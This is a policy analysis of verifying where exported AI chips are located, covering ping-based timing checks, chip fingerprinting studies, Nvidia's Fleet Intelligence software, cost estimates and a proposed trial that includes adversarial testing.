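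### How a ping-based check works

A ping-based check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signed number back. Because the number is new, a smuggler cannot replay an old reply.
3. The server checks the signature with the matching public key and records how long the reply took.
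4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The greatest possible distance to a chip is half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away.

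One server can only narrow the chip's location to a circle. Several servers in different places each produce a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

The chip also needs time to sign the number. If signing took 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 800 km away. But the server can safely subtract only the shortest time in which anyone could sign it. If it subtracted more, a smuggler with faster equipment could move the chip farther away and still answer in time.

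A smuggler cannot make a chip in Shanghai appear to be near Singapore by delaying its reply. If he held back the reply in the example for another 10 milliseconds, the server would calculate a limit of 2,000 km instead of 1,000 km. The larger circle contains the smaller one, so the result would be less precise but still correct.

Busy networks and indirect routes also slow replies, so a slow reply shows only that the server failed to confirm the chip's location, not that the chip has moved.

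The distance limit depends on the assumed signal speed. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through ordinary fibre, so if a smuggler could use a radio link for the whole route, the safe limit for a 10-millisecond reply would be 1,500 km. A cautious regulator could use the higher speed and accept larger circles.

The precision the check needs depends on the country. Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a server there could rule out that a chip is in China if the chip replied in less than about 20 milliseconds. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds. The same software could therefore work well in Singapore but often give no answer in Vietnam.

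### Timing tests on real machines

The H100 demonstration combined signed replies with timing on chips already on sale. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls it "rudimentary" and gives no accuracy figure. The demonstration is evidence that signed replies and timing can work together, but it doesn't establish how often they fail.

For *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented GPUs from cloud providers and checked whether the machines were where the providers claimed. Their most precise results came from RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices that volunteers host around the world. They also tested whether their timing measurements ruled out a list of false locations.

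Their first attempt was imprecise. They timed a machine in Sofia from 30 places, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That ruled out New York and eight other false locations, but not Reykjavik.

They did better with more devices:

| | Nvidia V100 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring devices | 167 | 169, one of them discarded |
| Distance from the provider's claimed site | Within 270 km | Within 44 km |
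| Radius of the smallest circle | 298 km | 79 km |
| False locations ruled out | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The two runs used almost the same number of devices, so the number alone does not explain the difference in precision. The B200 happened to have a device close by, which received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. A government that wanted precise results in Malaysia would therefore need servers in or near Malaysia, however many it had elsewhere.

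The discarded device had reported a physically impossible time, probably because its owner had registered it in the wrong place. The researchers could spot the error because the results from the other 168 devices were consistent with one another. A check that relied on only a few landmark servers would be more vulnerable to a mistake or to somebody taking control of a server.

The test has important limits as evidence for a chip mandate. Alpay and Alpay located only one machine of each type and relied solely on the provider's statement of where each one was. They also timed replies from the machines' ordinary network connections instead of signed replies from the chips, so the timings show where each machine was but not which chip it contained.

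The researchers identified the chip separately, by measuring tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach its memory. This method told two Blackwell chips apart every time, but the chips were different models. The experiment did not test whether it could distinguish chips of the same model, and a smuggler would more likely leave behind a chip of the same model as the one taken.

### Identifying a chip by its physical traits

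Tee and Happel compared 24 rented GPUs of the same model, the H200. They made many parts of each chip race to add one to a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect which part reaches the counter first, so the order of arrival works as a fingerprint. A number from the server changes the conditions of each race, which is meant to stop a smuggler from storing one fingerprint and sending it again.

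They ran the race ten times on each chip under each of two sets of conditions, 480 runs in total. They used eight runs from each set of ten to register the chip and the other two to test whether they could recognise it. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single test run, and 100% of the time when they took the better match from two runs (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

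An error rate of 1.2% would be a serious problem in a large deployment. If it held across 100,000 chips, one round of testing would misidentify about 1,200. Repeating the test would reduce the errors, but a test of 24 chips is too small to show by how much.

Combining the fingerprint with a location check would also be difficult because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, equivalent to 2,900 km. Tee and Happel say a usable fingerprint would need a consistent running time. They also want tests on more chips, at different temperatures, over the chips' working lives and against people trying to imitate the chips.

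None of these experiments is a complete trial. Alpay and Alpay timed machines without a signed reply from the chip, while Tee and Happel identified chips but did not locate them. The H100 demonstration combined timing with chip identification, but on a small scale and with no one trying to defeat it.

### Comparing the methods

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy rated ten ways to check exports, six of which concern location. The ratings are its researchers' judgements, not test results.

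| Location check | How established | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
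| Random requests to return a chip | New | High | Relatively invasive |
| Ping-based verification | New | High | Not invasive |

Even a highly rated method such as physical inspection can fail. According to prosecutors in the Super Micro case, the smugglers set out non-working copies of servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to count. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A ping-based check would have caught the copies, because a non-working server cannot sign a reply.

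Ping-based verification works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so unlike inspections, it cannot track a chip through shipping or storage. The Institute also warns that attackers could interfere with the network or the landmark servers. It recommends using pings as a first alert and inspecting in person when something seems wrong.

Physical attacks are another concern. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers. It concludes that governance features in chips would need strong protection against tampering, possibly even by states, and that this needs more research.

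The Institute's suggestion of random returns avoids most of these technical problems. Officials would choose a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A smuggler would have little time to bring the chip back from China. In one fleet of 1,056 GPUs, operators already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults, so removing a few more would add little burden. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

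Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also rate ping-based verification highly, so experts are more confident in the method than the published measurements alone would justify.

### What the checks would cost

In a 2024 report, the Institute estimated that developing the chip software, or firmware, would cost under $1 million and that landmark servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The annual range covers 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each.

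These figures are compatible because the first is a one-time cost and the second recurs every year. Over five years the total would be between about $13 million and $64 million. Across a million chips, the higher total is $64 per chip, while the chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each.

The estimate leaves out the cost of dealing with failed checks. If the server checked a million chips once a week and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce about 5,200 false alarms a year. If each took $2,000 of staff time to resolve, they would cost $10.4 million, almost as much as the largest server network. Both the error rate and the cost per alarm are invented, and nobody can estimate the total properly without a measured error rate.

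Customers would also have to install and maintain the software, and somebody would have to pay for security reviews. The published figures support the claim that the technology is cheap to build, but they don't show what a national programme would cost to run.

### Fleet Intelligence, from option to condition

Nvidia's own software provides the only evidence from a large deployment. Nvidia announced it in December 2025, describing it as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for managing data centres. The software collects readings such as temperature, power use and errors and sends them to an online dashboard, but it cannot change how a chip works.

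Nvidia (2026) released the software for general use as Fleet Intelligence on 11 May 2026. It is free to anyone who owns, operates or rents Nvidia's data-centre chips. The code that runs on the customer's machines is public, so outsiders can inspect what it collects.

Nvidia's technical description shows that the software was not mainly a location check. Customers group their machines into zones that correspond to physical sites or cloud locations. The description includes no timed challenge from a landmark server, though press reports in December 2025 said Nvidia had built a feature that used response times. The daily cryptographic check of a chip's identity works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Some of the 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence covers may therefore get no identity check, let alone a timed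 location check.

In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol in the software before they could become official partners, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware relayed the report in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, which gave providers a reason to enrol. Nvidia had not made clear whether existing partners would also have to.

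The requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November applies to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*.

In its announcement, Nvidia gave neither a start date nor a method for checking location during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

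It is also unclear who would notice a missing chip. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. A chip smuggled into China would probably just stop reporting its location, because whoever had it could remove the software. Somebody would need a list of the chips that should be reporting and enough staff to ask about those that had stopped.

Bloomberg recently found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had first shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Fleet Intelligence would have helped only if that customer had enrolled the servers and somebody had followed up when they disappeared.

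### How large 100,000 chips is

The figure of more than 100,000 chips is Nvidia's own count, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. 100,000 chips would be about six weeks' production of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. An Nvidia executive said in the autumn of 2026 that the company was making more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. If all of these were the main version of the rack, which holds 72 GPUs (Nvidia, 2026), Nvidia would make more than 72,000 of the GPUs a month.

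Many of those chips stay in the United States, where the mandate would not apply. The number of covered chips abroad would be a better comparison, but Nvidia has not given it alongside its own figure. Without it, nobody can tell whether the software reaches most of the relevant chips or a small fraction.

Even a complete count would not show how well the software works. Outsiders would also need to know how often it loses track of a chip that has not moved and how often it fails to detect that a chip has moved. They would need results from tests in which people try to deceive the software, and an independent auditor to confirm those results. A company that already monitors 100,000 chips should have much of the data on ordinary failures and could publish it without a new trial.

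### What political pressure contributed

No law required Nvidia to deploy the software, but the company faced the prospect of one. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence seven months after senators introduced the Chip Security Act, and the software was still voluntary when the House committee approved the bill in March 2026.

The software also had commercial uses. Lambda, an American cloud company that tried it early, praised its warnings of hardware failures. Customers like Lambda might have wanted it even if Congress had shown no interest in smuggling, so evidence about ordinary use can be gathered before the law requires the software.

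Political pressure explains the compulsory part much better. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) dates the first reports about Huang and the alleged Chinese intelligence asset to 29 October. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. Nvidia announced the requirement for foreign neoclouds a week after that, the day before he answered questions in Congress. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* says the measures were a response to growing scrutiny from lawmakers.

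Pressure of this kind may not last, and Nvidia's requirement does not bind AMD or any other chipmaker.

### How far the industry's demands have been met

The evidence meets some of the demands in the July 2025 letter better than others. These are the results as of 4 December 2026:

| Demand | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Establish how much diversion there is | Partly met | Epoch AI has a detailed estimate, but its range is very wide |
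| Strengthen ordinary enforcement first | Partly met | Prosecutors have brought large cases, and the administration has asked for $450 million for the export bureau in 2027 |
| Assess whether the checks would work | Partly met | Experts have compared the methods, but nobody has published a measured effect on smuggling |
| Weigh the costs and risks | Partly met | Estimates cover the software and servers, but not the handling of false alarms |
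| Agree on technical standards | Unmet | Researchers use different measures of success, and Huizenga's amendment sets none |
| Hold a review led by the federal standards agency | Unmet | The amendment would start a Commerce Department study only after enactment |
| Test in real conditions | Partly met | Researchers have located rented machines, and Nvidia monitors working data centres |
| Test against attackers | Unmet | The published tests had no opponent |
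| Validate at global scale | Unmet | Nvidia's count comes with no error rates or independent audit |

Chip location verification does not fully meet any of the industry's demands for proof. This justifies delay less than it seems to, because the most important gap, the lack of testing against attackers, is also one of the easiest to fill. Validation at global scale would take far longer and would add little until it was known whether the check could resist a determined smuggler.

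### A trial that would settle the rest

Huizenga's amendment would give the Commerce Secretary 210 days to report to Congress. A useful trial could fit into that time if officials spent 60 days setting it up, 90 days running it and 60 days analysing the results. It would need two parts, one for honest customers and one for attackers.

In the first part of the trial, officials could choose 100 data centres at random in about ten countries and check 300 chips in each once a day for 90 days, for a total of 2.7 million checks on 30,000 chips. The sample should include both Hopper and Blackwell chips, sites with strict firewalls, and places close to China's border. If one check in 10,000 produced a false alarm, the trial would record about 270, enough to measure the rate reasonably well if the alarms are independent.

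The 300 chips may not fail independently. Chips in the same building share a network, so one firewall change could make all 300 fail together. The number of sites therefore matters more than the number of chips. By the rule of three, 100 sites without a building-wide failure would suggest that fewer than about 3% of similar sites would have one over a period as long as the trial. Inspectors should also visit some sites or ask for chips back, so that the trial does not rely on customers' reports of where the chips are.

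For the second part, an independent team would receive chips, full physical access to them and a realistic budget. Organisers would move some of the chips to another country that may legally receive them, and the team would try to make it look as if those chips had not moved. The people running the location check would not know which chips had been moved.

The cost of hiding each additional chip is a more useful result than a success rate, which would be misleading because a trick that works once may work every time. The check might still deter large smuggling operations if the team had to take every chip apart in a specialist laboratory, but it would have failed if the team could copy one piece of software onto 10,000 chips. Officials could publish the cost and give the details of the attack only to manufacturers.

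The department should publish its pass marks before the trial begins. For example, it could require the check to confirm the right country within a day for 99% of chips whose location was declared correctly, raise a false alarm on fewer than one check in 10,000 after a second attempt, and leave no way to hide chips in bulk through software alone. These figures are a starting point, and the trade associations could propose others, but they would then have to say which results would satisfy them.

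Nvidia could start measuring false alarms now, without waiting for customers or Congress, because it operates hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service. That would allow a test on a larger fleet than the one it announced in November. Someone else should test how well the system resists attackers, because Nvidia would have a strong interest in the result.
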